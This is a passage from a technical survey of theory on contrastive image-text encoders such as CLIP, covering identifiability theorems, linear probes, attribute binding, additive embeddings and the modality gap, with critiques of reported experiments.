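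The second check estimates the bound on the remainder, which is proportional to the total variation distance times |log ε|. As a substitute for the posterior, Liu and colleagues rescaled the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to 1, as if a word could have only one of the 27 properties. They then estimated ε as 1 minus the largest of these values. The theorem assumes that ε is close to zero, but the estimate was above 0.7473 for 95% of the inputs. The product was at most 0.086, largely because |log 0.7473| is only 0.29. With ε = 0.001 and the largest distance they measured, 0.294, it would have been 2.03. The small product is therefore no evidence that the remainder is negligible, since the product shrinks as ε moves away from zero.

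## Continuous concepts and concepts that only one modality shows

Some concepts are continuous, such as the direction a dog is facing. A second family of theorems covers them by assuming that an unknown invertible function, the generator, maps a vector z of concept values to the image. The image then determines z, so the posterior puts all its probability on a single value, and the probe predicts that value by linear regression instead of returning a probability. This works for every concept if z is a linear function of the embedding.

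### Recovering a point on a sphere

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies a single encoder f trained with InfoNCE on pairs of related images. It assumes that the first image's concept vector z is uniformly distributed over the unit sphere in N-dimensional space. It also assumes that, given z, the second image's concept vector z̃ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, with density on the sphere proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The larger κ is, the closer z̃ tends to be to z.

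These assumptions make the PMI very simple. Because the generator is invertible, the PMI of two images equals the PMI of their concept vectors. Dividing the density of z̃ given z by the uniform density gives

PMI(x, x̃) = κ z·z̃ + constant

The sphere is rotationally symmetric, so the constant is the same for every z. Apart from this constant, the PMI is therefore an inner product of concept vectors, without the logarithm of a sum that complicated the discrete case.

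Let h(z) be the embedding of the image generated from z. As with images and captions, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution of z̃ given z, here proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), agrees with the true one. If all embeddings have length √(τκ), agreement means that

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃   for all z and z̃

The fixed length rules out an offset, since both sides must equal τκ when z̃ = z. (The paper prints this equation without the τ.) The last step is to show that h is linear. To show this, Zimmermann and colleagues use an extension of the Mazur-Ulam theorem, which concerns distance-preserving maps, and assume that h is differentiable. *The Loss Is Not Enough* removes that assumption.

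A short argument with anchors, like the one for two models, gives the same result. The anchors are N perpendicular unit vectors e_1, ..., e_N. By the equation above, their embeddings are also perpendicular and so form a basis, and the component of h(z) along h(e_i) is proportional to z_i. Therefore h(z) = √(τκ) Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q.

For the direction θ in which a dog is facing, z is (cos θ, sin θ), and a linear regression on the embedding returns both coordinates exactly. The regression can't return θ in degrees, because θ jumps from 359 to 0 at one point on the circle. A linear probe's success can therefore depend on how the labels encode the concept.

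Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two models to each other, but both could be the same nonlinear function of z. Zimmermann and colleagues relate the model to the concepts themselves, but they must assume a particular distribution of pairs.

They also prove a version for convex bodies, such as boxes. The concept values are uniform in the body, the density of z̃ falls off exponentially with its distance from z, and the loss uses the same distance in place of the inner product. The embedding is then an affine function of z (a linear map plus a constant). For some distances, each coordinate of the embedding corresponds to a single concept. One such distance is L1, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have an L1 distance of 2, but rotating the plane by 45 degrees reduces it to about 1.41. Rotating the embedding would therefore change the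 scores, while swapping its coordinates or flipping their signs would not.

### Coupled concepts in images and captions

*Beyond DAGs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends both results to two modalities. An image depends on concepts z_x and image-specific variables m_x, such as background noise, and a caption depends on concepts z_t and text-specific variables m_t, such as sentence structure. The model connects z_x and z_t with an undirected edge because some captions describe existing pictures, while some pictures are generated from existing text.

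On the sphere, z_x is uniform and z_t given z_x follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution. The PMI of image and caption is then κ z_x·z_t plus a constant, and does not depend on the variables m_x and m_t. Liu and colleagues conclude that f(x) = Az_x + c for an orthogonal matrix A. In convex bodies, they show that f recovers the coordinates of z_x up to permutation and rescaling.

The convex-body result cannot be exact for a two-directional loss, which requires the distribution of z_x given z_t to depend only on the distance between them. Near the edge of a box, part of the exponential distribution around z_x falls outside the box, so its normalising factor varies with z_x. By Bayes' rule, this factor also appears in the distribution of z_x given z_t, which therefore depends on more than distance. The restriction to permutations also depends on the choice of distance and body. With Euclidean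 distance in a ball, any rotation would fit equally well.

Liu and colleagues tested the theorems on synthetic data, including data that violated the assumptions. The table shows how well a linear regression related the embedding to the true concepts in some of their settings for the first theorem:

| True concept space and distribution | Distribution of the partner | Space assumed by the model | R² |
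|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, uniform | von Mises-Fisher | sphere | 0.995 |
| Sphere, uniform | normal | sphere | 0.987 |
| Sphere, normal | normal | sphere | 0.959 |
| Box, uniform | normal | unbounded | 0.905 |
| Unbounded, Laplace | normal | unbounded | 0.885 |

The unexplained share of the variance rises from 0.5% in the first row to 11.5% in the last. They describe the violations as having no significant effect, but the increase matters if a probe is supposed to return exact values. For the convex-body theorem, the mean correlation between concepts and matching coordinates ranged from 0.96 to 0.99.

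They also tried to separate individual concepts in CLIP's embeddings with FastICA, a linear ICA method that looks for independent directions. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, they trained a decoder to turn the resulting coordinates back into images. They report 16 attributes that each change as a single coordinate varies.

The sphere theorem gives no reason to expect FastICA to find meaningful directions in CLIP's embeddings. If z_x is uniform on the sphere, then Az_x is also uniform for every orthogonal matrix A. FastICA uses only the distribution of the embeddings, which is the same for all these matrices, so it cannot identify the right one. If the directions it finds in CLIP are meaningful, CLIP's embeddings must depart from the uniform distribution that the theorem assumes.

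A second test used ImageNet with two labelled images per class. For the most accurate of four CLIP encoders, a linear probe reached 44.97% accuracy on the original embeddings, 45.52% after FastICA, and 46.57% after principal component analysis followed by FastICA. On four altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, the average accuracies were 32.51%, 34.43% and 37.13%, in the same order. Liu and colleagues take the improvement as support for their theory. But an invertible linear map does not change which outputs a linear probe can produce, so if the method keeps all the coordinates, the gain must come from how the probe is fitted to only 2,000 images. FastICA also gives every direction the same variance, which alone can change the effect of a penalty on large weights. A comparison with a method that equalises the variances without finding independent directions would show whether independence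 matters.

### Pairs that vary too little

The von Mises-Fisher distribution gives every point on the sphere a positive density, so a picture's partner can have any concept values. Real pairs are more restricted. Two crops of the same photograph always show the same animal, and so do a photograph and a caption that names the animal correctly.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* turns this into a diversity condition on sampling, whereas the earlier condition was on caption embeddings. For almost every z, the partner of z must have a positive probability of falling in any region of the concept space that has positive probability overall, so pairs must vary in every direction of that space.

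Suppose instead that z = (u, v) and that partners always share u. *The Loss Is Not Enough* proves that some nonlinear embedding then has a lower loss than every orthogonal one. This embedding multiplies v by a factor λ slightly below 1 and rescales the vector to length 1. Because partners differ only in v, this brings them closer together by an amount proportional to 1 − λ. It also makes mismatched images slightly harder to tell apart, but the resulting increase in loss grows only with (1 − λ)², so shrinking v by a small enough amount lowers the loss overall.

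The experiments used a sphere in three dimensions and five generators. The encoder was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a general-purpose network with no built-in knowledge of the generator. To violate the condition, partners always shared the first coordinate. The table shows the R² of a linear regression between embeddings and concepts, averaged over five runs:

| Generator | Condition holds | Condition violated | Violated, adapted loss | Violated, encoder built to invert the generator |
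|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Patches, each rotated separately | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

The drop affects the shared coordinate as well as the two that vary within pairs. If the 0.06 for the identity is the usual average over three coordinates, the R² of the shared coordinate was at most about 0.18. In that case, a linear probe could hardly recover even the concept that was always the same within a pair. The spiral is an exception, but its R² had a standard deviation of 0.33 between runs.

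The adapted loss draws the mismatched images only from those that share u with the matched image. Orthogonal embeddings minimise this loss, but so do others. On the sphere, points with the same first coordinate form a circle, and the adapted loss never compares points on different circles. Rotating each circle by its own angle therefore leaves the loss unchanged but makes the embedding nonlinear. This freedom may be why R² rose only to about 0.6. In practice, u is unknown, and the paper presents the adapted loss more as a diagnostic tool than as a replacement for the standard loss.

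The right architecture helped more, but the encoders in the last column mirrored the structure of their generators, which built in much of the solution. For a more realistic comparison, the paper reports how accurately linear probes predicted the class of an image from three networks of similar size trained on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network (ResNet-18), whose design suits images best, did better than a vision transformer, which did better than an MLP. The gap was wider when the alterations used to make training pairs did not include cropping, so that the pairs varied less. The paper does not regard probe accuracy as a direct test of recovery.

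Recovery can also fail when the sampling condition holds. Suppose a dog's partner is as likely to face the opposite way as the same way, with a density proportional to exp(κ cos 2(θ − θ̃)). All directions are possible, so the condition holds. But (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) is an optimal embedding, which is the same for opposite directions. A linear regression for cos θ on this embedding therefore has an R² of zero.

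The sampling condition is compatible with the discrete results, where captions that fixed the configuration gave the cleanest formula. The photographs in those results could be blurred, and the resulting uncertainty gave the PMI intermediate values. When both inputs reveal a continuous concept exactly and always agree on it, the PMI is infinite for matching values and minus infinity for all others. It then lacks the information about which values are close to each other that made the embedding linear on the sphere.

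### Recovering the shared block

Daunhawer and colleagues study the case where some concepts, which they call content, are identical in both modalities. Other concepts, called style, can differ between an image and its caption, and some variables affect only one modality. Their theorem concerns encoders with as many coordinates as there are content concepts, each between 0 and 1. The loss is an idealised form of the contrastive loss for large batches. It equals the average distance between matched embeddings minus the average entropy of the two encoders' outputs.

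The distance is zero only if the image and caption embeddings are always equal, so they can depend only on the content. The entropy is highest when the embeddings fill the available cube uniformly, which forces them to use all of the content. The optimal embedding is therefore an invertible function of the content, a property called block identifiability. The embedding separates the content from everything else but does not separate the individual content concepts or make them linearly readable.

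With one content concept, the embedding must be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the concept has a standard normal distribution, the embedding is therefore its cumulative probability (or 1 minus that). A linear regression of the concept on this embedding has an R² of 0.955 but underestimates large values, predicting 1.62 when the true value is 2 and 1.69 when it is 3. With two concepts, the embedding can also rotate points inside a disc by an angle that varies with their distance from its centre. This keeps the distribution uniform and the loss unchanged, but makes the relation to the concepts even less linear.

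Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem with nonlinear regression, as block identifiability requires. In simulations with separate generators for the two modalities, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 for modality-specific variables. For style, it was 0.00 when style was independent of content, but between 0.56 and 0.89 when there were statistical or causal dependencies.

Daunhawer and colleagues then paired rendered scenes with generated descriptions. The object's shape and position were content, and its colour was style because the colour names in the descriptions came from a randomly chosen palette. Embeddings with at least three or four coordinates encoded the content well. Larger embeddings also encoded colour, partly because colour depended on position. The embeddings mostly omitted the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which the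 text never mentioned. But the text embeddings retained some information about phrasing, which had nothing to do with the image. A classifier identified which of five types of phrasing a description used with 48–80% accuracy. They attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables.

### Captions that omit or alter concepts

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to imperfect captions, which may leave out certain concepts (selection bias) or sometimes give a concept the wrong value, such as "red" for a black cat (perturbation bias). The theorem is that optimal encoders with one coordinate per unaffected concept recover exactly the block of unaffected concepts, but again only up to an invertible function. This holds however the concepts depend on one another.

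The simulation had ten normally distributed concepts and five variables specific to each modality. Captions either omitted some concepts or added noise to them with probability 0.75. When the concepts were independent, nonlinear regression recovered the unaffected ones with an R² of about 1 and the omitted ones with an R² of about 0. Linear regression also gave high R² values for the unaffected concepts, which the theorem does not guarantee. The normal distribution example suggests one reason, since linear regression loses less than 5% of the variance when a normal variable is squeezed into the interval from 0 to 1.

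A second experiment used MPI3D-Complex, a set of real photographs of objects in a controlled setting. Cai and colleagues generated captions that covered between one and five concepts: colour, shape, size, camera height and background colour. In another series, the captions covered all five but gave wrong values 90% of the time for up to four of them. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, to measure how well a nonlinear classifier could predict each concept. The coefficient was 0 for every omitted or altered concept and at least 0.8 for all the others.

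The result for omitted concepts agrees with the discrete theory. If a concept never changes which captions are likely, p(y|x) depends only on the posterior of the other concepts. For example, the captions in the dog-and-cat collection might all name only the animal. Two photographs with the same p(dog|x) then have the same embedding under the diversity condition on caption embeddings, even if one shows a lawn and the other a sofa.

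A probe for the omitted concept can still beat guessing if that concept is correlated with one the embedding captures. The earlier collection has 36.6% dogs outdoors, 36.6% cats indoors and 13.4% of each other combination. If the animal is always clear, the best probe for "outdoors" outputs 0.73 for every dog and 0.27 for every cat. It is calibrated and right 73% of the time, although the embedding contains nothing about the background itself. Cai and colleagues found the same effect in rendered scenes whose concepts depended on one another. When the captions included the object's position, its colour became partly predictable even though the captions did not mention colour.

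By contrast, captions still carry information about altered concepts, even though they are unreliable. If captions name the wrong place 30% of the time, the optimal scores of "outdoors" and "indoors" for a clear outdoor photograph still differ by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. For a clear indoor photograph, the difference is −0.85. An encoder with enough coordinates therefore has to preserve the place to reach the minimum of the standard loss. Even captions that are wrong 90% of the time are informative, unless the errors make all the values equally likely. The theorem excludes altered concepts because its encoders have just enough coordinates for the unaffected ones. Daunhawer and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that an embedding of unlimited size can encode any shared concept, even one that the two modalities share only imperfectly.

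Captions can also be correct but coarse. When Cai and colleagues replaced continuous colours with colour names in the rendered scenes, the R² for these colours fell somewhat but remained relatively high. This is a mild form of the problem with vague captions, because a colour name covers a range of hues, so its PMI again contains the logarithm of an average.

Losing a concept can be useful when its distribution changes between training and testing. Cai and colleagues simulated such a change for two concepts, and classifiers generalised better when the captions had omitted or altered them, because the embedding did not contain them. But the loss is a drawback if the embedding has to support many different probes, since it will lack any concept that the captions consistently omit. Cai and colleagues argue that adding more data of the same kind does not fix this.

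### Varied captions

*SmartCLIP* allows captions to omit concepts. It describes each caption by a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which concepts the caption mentions. The paper proves that, for any group of captions, one can recover the concepts they all share, such as the bear in the previous section's example, and the concepts that at least one of them mentions. The proof assumes that every mask occurs with all possible concept values, which would be false if people tend to leave out unremarkable backgrounds. The concepts are also recovered only up to an invertible function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover them.

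The SmartCLIP model adds a network that predicts the mask from the caption. It multiplies each image embedding by the mask, then scores the pair by the cosine between the masked image embedding and the caption embedding. A penalty keeps the masks small. The length of the masked embedding depends on both the image and the caption, so the score is no longer an inner product of f(x) with a caption vector, and the linear results of the earlier sections do not carry over directly.

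The model is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on about a million images with long captions. On Urban1k, a dataset with long descriptions, it found the right caption for an image 90.0% of the time, compared with 68.1% for CLIP and 78.9% for Long-CLIP, an earlier model for long captions. But the larger version's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for CLIP.

The paper also tested the effect of caption variety by training on one, three or five captions per image. Using five captions instead of one raised retrieval accuracy on Flickr30K, a dataset with short captions, from 53.6% to 56.4% in one direction and from 39.3% to 41.2% in the other. On long captions, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5% in one direction and hardly changed in the other. The effects are modest, and retrieval accuracy does not measure whether a concept that only some captions mention is linearly readable.

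An optimal encoder would keep such a concept even without masks, but rare mentions contribute little to the loss. Suppose one caption in a thousand says whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, every picture shows this clearly, and half the pictures are outdoors. Ignoring the concept would then increase the image-to-caption loss by only 0.001 × log 2, or about 0.0007.

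## Tests on trained image-text encoders

Trained encoders can represent a concept poorly if it barely affects the loss, so theorems about optimal encoders need to be tested on trained ones. Experiments on CLIP, SigLIP and similar models have measured several properties that are easy to confuse. A concept is linearly separable if a linear classifier on the embedding predicts its value correctly. An embedding is additive if it is a sum of vectors, one for each concept value in the image. A probe recovers the posterior if its output equals p(c_k|x). An embedding can separate concepts without being additive, and neither property guarantees that a probe recovers the posterior.

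### Attribute binding

If a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle, an encoder may represent both colours and both shapes but not which shape is orange. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this on rendered scenes with two objects. The scenes came from CLEVR (simple coloured shapes), PUG:SPAR (animals) and PUG:SPARE, their version of PUG:SPAR in which an animal's attribute no longer depends on its position.

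First, they checked whether each image had a higher cosine with its correct caption or with the same caption with the attributes swapped. Then they trained separate linear probes on image and caption embeddings to predict the attribute of one particular object. The test scenes showed compositions absent from the training scenes. Finally, with both encoders frozen, they learned a matrix M that changed the score from f(x)·g(y) to f(x)·Mg(y), and repeated the caption test. The table shows the accuracies on test scenes.

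| Dataset | Correct or swapped caption | Image probe | Caption probe | Correct or swapped caption, with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Chance accuracy in the caption tests is 0.5, so CLIP's own scores hardly distinguish the two captions. For the probes on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, Koishigarina and colleagues use a chance level of 0.12, since there are eight attributes. That baseline is too low, because if an embedding only listed the two colours in a scene, a probe could pick one and be right about half the time. The image probes still score far above 0.5.

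Probes on control encoders, which were trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. The caption result is well above one half, so the control text encoder evidently kept some binding information that its training did not require. With more objects per scene, the accuracy of CLIP's caption probes stayed above 0.8, while that of its image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6.

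In another experiment, linear classifiers had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and their accuracy exceeded 0.80 with up to 35 objects. An unordered collection of features could be enough for this if it included counts. The number of red objects minus the number of cubes is 1 if the red sphere is present and 0 if it is not, and this difference is linear in the counts. Koishigarina and colleagues argue that an unordered collection could not be enough, since red things and spheres are present either way, but their argument applies only to collections without counts. It is doubtful that CLIP counts precisely enough for this, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

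### What the binding results imply for prompts

At the optimum of the contrastive loss, the correct and the swapped caption would have very different scores for a clear picture. CLIP is therefore far from the optimum on such captions, but improving on them would lower the loss very little. Suppose an image always comes with the correct caption but the encoders give both versions the same score. This raises the image's loss by log(1 + ρ), where ρ is the frequency of the swapped caption divided by that of the correct one. If the two are equally common, the increase is 0.69. But captions with "green grass and a brown dog" are far more common than captions with "brown grass and a green dog". If ρ is 1/99, the increase is only 0.01, because the words alone almost determine which color goes with which noun.

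To train M, Koishigarina and colleagues added a swapped version of every caption to the batch, so the model always had to choose between the two versions. If swapping twice restores the original caption, the optimal score is log p(y|x), minus the logarithm of the two versions' average frequency, plus an offset a(x). Both versions have the same average, so their scores would differ by exactly log [p(y|x)/p(y′|x)], where y′ is the swapped caption. However, M is a single matrix on top of frozen encoders, so it may not reach this optimum.

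The same method helped on ordinary photographs. With M fitted on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, it raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 on the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark that tests swapped words. With M fitted on captions from the web, accuracy rose to 0.68. M made classification of single objects slightly worse.

On these scenes, the prompt-based probe g("orange square and blue triangle") − g("blue square and orange triangle") has close to chance accuracy, while a trained probe is at least 95% accurate. A prompt-based probe can therefore fail even when the image embedding contains the concept.

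The cosines between images and captions do contain the binding information, though. If the differences between caption embeddings span the whole space, any trained probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of those differences, and its output is the same weighted sum of score differences. The information is spread over the scores of many captions rather than concentrated in the two that describe the binding.

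### Additive caption embeddings

In 2023, Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether CLIP's embedding of a composite caption is a sum of simpler vectors. For the dog-and-cat collection, this would mean

g("dog, outdoors") = u_0 + u_dog + u_outdoors

and likewise for the other three captions, with the same u_0 and the same vector for each concept value. They call these vectors ideal words. With equal weights, the closest additive approximation comes from simple averages: u_0 is the mean of all the caption embeddings, and u_dog is the mean of the embeddings that mention a dog, minus u_0.

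The four captions are additive exactly when the combination

g("dog, outdoors") − g("dog, indoors") − g("cat, outdoors") + g("cat, indoors")

is zero. Its inner product with f(x) determines how the two concepts interact in the posterior. If each caption fixes its configuration and the encoders fit the PMI, then

J(x) = f(x)·[the combination above] + J_0

where J(x) is the interaction term from the section on single concepts, f(x) includes the division by the temperature, and J_0 is the value of J in the prior. Additive captions therefore mean that J is the same for every image. The converse also holds if the image embeddings span the space. Trager and colleagues prove the equivalence in a slightly different form, with concepts that are independent given the image. Their model has no separate factor for caption frequency, so J_0 does not appear.

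Additivity is relevant to probes because a constant J limits the error of a well-chosen linear probe to |J|/2 in log-odds. But this result is about the distribution implied by the model's scores, so it can be extended to the true posterior only if those scores are close to the PMI.

CLIP's caption embeddings are only roughly additive. Trager and colleagues measured the mean squared distance from the embeddings to the nearest additive set, using adjective-noun captions from two datasets, MIT-States (everyday objects in various states) and UT Zappos (shoes). The distance was 0.23 for MIT-States and 0.16 for UT Zappos, compared with average squared distances between two embeddings of 0.78 and 0.58.

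They also report 0.10 and 0.14 for an untrained encoder on UT Zappos. These numbers cannot both be as described, because the mean of all embeddings is itself an additive approximation, which limits the first number to at most half of the second. It would be unwise to calculate an exact share of variance from any of these figures.

Some of the additivity comes from shared words. Even an untrained text encoder gives captions such as "a red car" and "a red house" a roughly additive arrangement. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words, the pattern appeared only after training. Additivity is weaker when the combinations include idioms such as "Black Friday". The squared distance was 0.053 for "black" and "green" combined with "car" and "bike", but 0.225 for the same colours combined with "Friday" and "day".

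Replacing the captions with their additive approximations did little harm to classification. On MIT-States, which has 28,175 adjective-noun pairs, CLIP identified the right pair for 7.7% of the images when it used a separate caption for each pair, and for 11.5% when it used 360 ideal words instead. On UT Zappos, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

Averaging over a second concept also made prompts less sensitive to that concept. On Waterbirds, where the background is often misleading, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%.

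This replacement can change the probabilities without changing the predicted labels. Trager and colleagues prove that the additive approximation predicts the same configuration for an image as long as the most likely value of each concept does not depend on the values of the others. For example, if the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" are 4 outdoors and 0.5 indoors, the approximation uses their average, 2.25, for both. The predicted label is still "dog", but the probability of a dog rather than a cat indoors rises from 0.62 to 0.90.

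### Additive image embeddings

Uselis and colleagues tested additivity on the image side. They compared several families of image-text models (CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP) with DINO, a family of vision models trained without captions. The main datasets were PUG-Animal (rendered animals), dSprites (simple shapes of varying size, position and colour) and MPI3D. Every image in these datasets has a known value for each concept.

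The vector for each concept value was estimated by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that value. R² is the share of the variance that sums of these vectors explain. It was computed using only the directions that trained probes use, in a space rescaled so that a few strong directions could not dominate the result. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained models, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Much of the variation in the directions that probes use is therefore not additive.

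This is not necessarily a problem for probes. R² measures how well the embedding fits a sum in which each concept value always adds the same vector, but the log-posterior formula does not imply such a sum. When the posterior factorises, the formula makes the embedding a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a concept's log-odds, and the log-odds of one concept can depend on the value of another. Suppose the log-odds of a square against a circle are 9 or −9 for large objects and 1 or −1 for small ones, which are harder to recognise. In the coordinate that contains these log-odds, the best additive approximation outputs 5 or −5 and explains only 61% of the variance, but a probe that reads the coordinate directly recovers the log-odds exactly.

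Uselis and colleagues also tested whether additive embeddings help probes handle new combinations of concepts. They trained one linear probe per concept on 10% of all combinations and tested the probes on another 10%. Models with a higher R² had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and a randomly initialised encoder scored low on both. The relation persisted when they varied the share of combinations used for training. With text prompts as probes, they found the same trend on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a fourth dataset.

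A correlation across models does not show that additivity causes the better accuracy, because larger or better-trained encoders may score higher on both. The two measures are also not fully independent. R² was computed along the probes' directions, and a poor probe's direction may have little to do with the concept.

The theory of Uselis and colleagues also predicts that changes in different concepts move the embedding in perpendicular directions. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. Between directions for the same concept, the cosine was about 0.53 to 0.55. The vectors for ordered or continuous concepts, such as size, mostly varied in four dimensions or fewer. DINO has no text encoder but fits the overall pattern, so captions cannot be the only source of additive structure.

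Images can contribute structure even before training. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) represented each category in a hierarchy of ImageNet objects by a vector and checked whether a category such as "dog" was closer in angle to its own subcategories than to categories in other branches. For image vectors, the table shows the average percentage of categories outside the branch that violated this ordering, before and after shuffling the hierarchy.

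| Representation | Violations | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP image encoder | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Text embeddings had few violations only after training. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the image embeddings are fixed. In this model, an image of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The text embedding of "dog" then moves towards the average embedding of the images captioned "dog", which come from the whole dog branch.

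The experiment concerns the order of cosines, which can be right even if the embedding is not additive. Its main relevance here is that some of the geometry is already in the pixels, so a trained encoder must be compared with an untrained one.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly. Researchers call this the modality gap. Much of the gap is a difference between the average image and caption embeddings. Trager and colleagues suggested treating modality like another concept, with one vector for "image" and another for "text".

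Image and caption embeddings can have a gap between them even when the scores are optimal. The square-root construction for unit-length embeddings adds two coordinates that do not affect the scores but, when positive, make image and caption vectors perfectly separable.

A constant offset does not harm a probe trained on images. Suppose that every image embedding contains the same additional vector m. Then

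w·(f(x) + m) + w_0 = w·f(x) + (w_0 + w·m)

and training can compensate by subtracting w·m from the offset w_0. The weights and the probabilities stay the same.

A constant offset can change the probabilities computed from prompts only if it is in the image embeddings. A vector t added to every caption embedding adds f(x)·t/τ to the scores of all prompts for an image, so it cancels in the softmax. A vector m added to every image embedding adds m·g(y)/τ, which can differ between prompts and has the same effect as wrong base rates. If m·g(y) is 0.01 higher for "a dog" than for "a cat", the log-odds of dog rises by 1 at CLIP's lowest temperature, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.96. Because the shift is the same for all images, a constant fitted on labelled images can remove it. A probe trained on captions and then applied to images needs a similar correction to w_0.

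Subtracting the mean and then rescaling every vector to length 1 is riskier. If two photographs' vectors have lengths 0.5 and 0.8 after subtraction, rescaling multiplies their contributions to the log-odds by 2 and 1.25, so no single offset or temperature can undo it.

The gap includes more than a constant vector. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the embeddings of six CLIP and SigLIP models into learned directions. They assumed that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. To encourage this, they added a small loss term that rewards similar activations for an image and its caption.

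This penalty could create shared directions that are not in the data, so they first tested it on artificial data with known directions. When the assumption held, the share of correctly matched activations rose from 0.29 to 0.52. When it did not, the standard and modified autoencoders both reached about 0.82, so the penalty did not appear to create false shared directions.

In the trained image-text models, all of the alignment between images and captions came from directions active for both. The gap between them was due to directions active for only one, a few of which had high activations and acted as nearly constant offsets. Removing these one-sided directions closed the gap without reducing performance. Earlier attempts to close it by shifting the means or deleting a few coordinates had mostly made matching worse.

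The result suggests that prompts can work without the one-sided directions, because they need only what images and captions share. Other probes may need those directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues give cropping artefacts as an example of information specific to images, and a trained probe for cropping would need the directions that contain it.

### Probabilities on trained encoders

The results above are accuracies, shares of variance and cosines. None of them measures calibration error or compares a probe's output with a known posterior. They cannot replace such a comparison, because rescaling a probe's log-odds does not change them.

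Accuracy on the swapped captions is a poor guide to whether the probabilities are calibrated or close to the posterior. If the scores for the two captions always tie, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated but far from the posterior for a clear picture. If the cosines instead differ by 0.02, and which caption scores higher is random, the softmax at CLIP's lowest temperature gives the higher-scoring caption a probability of 0.88. The accuracy is still 50%, but the probabilities are badly miscalibrated. Fitting a higher temperature would bring them back towards 0.5 without making them closer to the posterior.

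The way in which researchers collect labelled images also affects whether a linear probe can be exact. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a simple concept as a linear function t = a·z of an underlying representation z, such as the intensity of red. Someone who collects images with intensity b judges the intensity with some error, so the selected images have a density proportional to p(z)q(b − t), where q is the density of the error. If the error is normally distributed with variance 1, the log-odds that an image comes from this selection and not from the full collection is

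−t²/2 + bt + constant

This is quadratic in t, so a linear probe cannot return it even if the embedding contains t exactly. For b = 2, the log-odds is highest at t = 2 and falls for redder images. If the probe instead compares a selection with b = 2 to one with b = 0, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving 2t plus a constant, which a linear probe can return exactly. The same embedding can therefore pass or fail a test of probabilities depending on which images are used as negatives.

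Most of the rendered datasets are unsuitable for such a test, because each image leaves little doubt about its concepts. A suitable test needs images with intermediate posteriors. An experimenter could render each configuration once, choose one at random, and add normally distributed noise of known variance σ² to its pixels. With equally common configurations, Bayes' rule then gives

p(c|x) ∝ exp( −|x − x_c|² / 2σ² )

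where x is the noisy image and x_c is the clean image of configuration c. Adding up the configurations that share a concept value gives the exact posterior to compare with the probe. This would test the probe on the artificial collection, not on the web photographs that the encoder was trained on.

For real photographs, one can estimate the posterior by asking many people to label the same ambiguous image and taking the share who choose each label. If 90% of people would say "dog", the standard error of that share is about 0.09 with ten people and 0.04 with fifty, so detecting a small systematic error in the probe would take many images. The shares also estimate how people would label the image, which can differ from the posterior. If everyone labels a blurred animal "dog" even though one in ten such pictures shows a fox, the share for "dog" is 1 while p(dog|x) is 0.9.

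## What a successful probe shows about the encoder

A linear probe directly tests whether an encoder represents a concept in Lee and colleagues' sense, because their definition of linear representation matches the form of the probe. People who train an accurate probe usually conclude that the encoder represents the concept, but they usually mean more than this definition covers. They expect that the encoder learned the concept in training, that the probe responds to this concept and not to a correlated one, and that later computation uses the concept. A probe can be highly accurate when any of these is false.

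### Random labels

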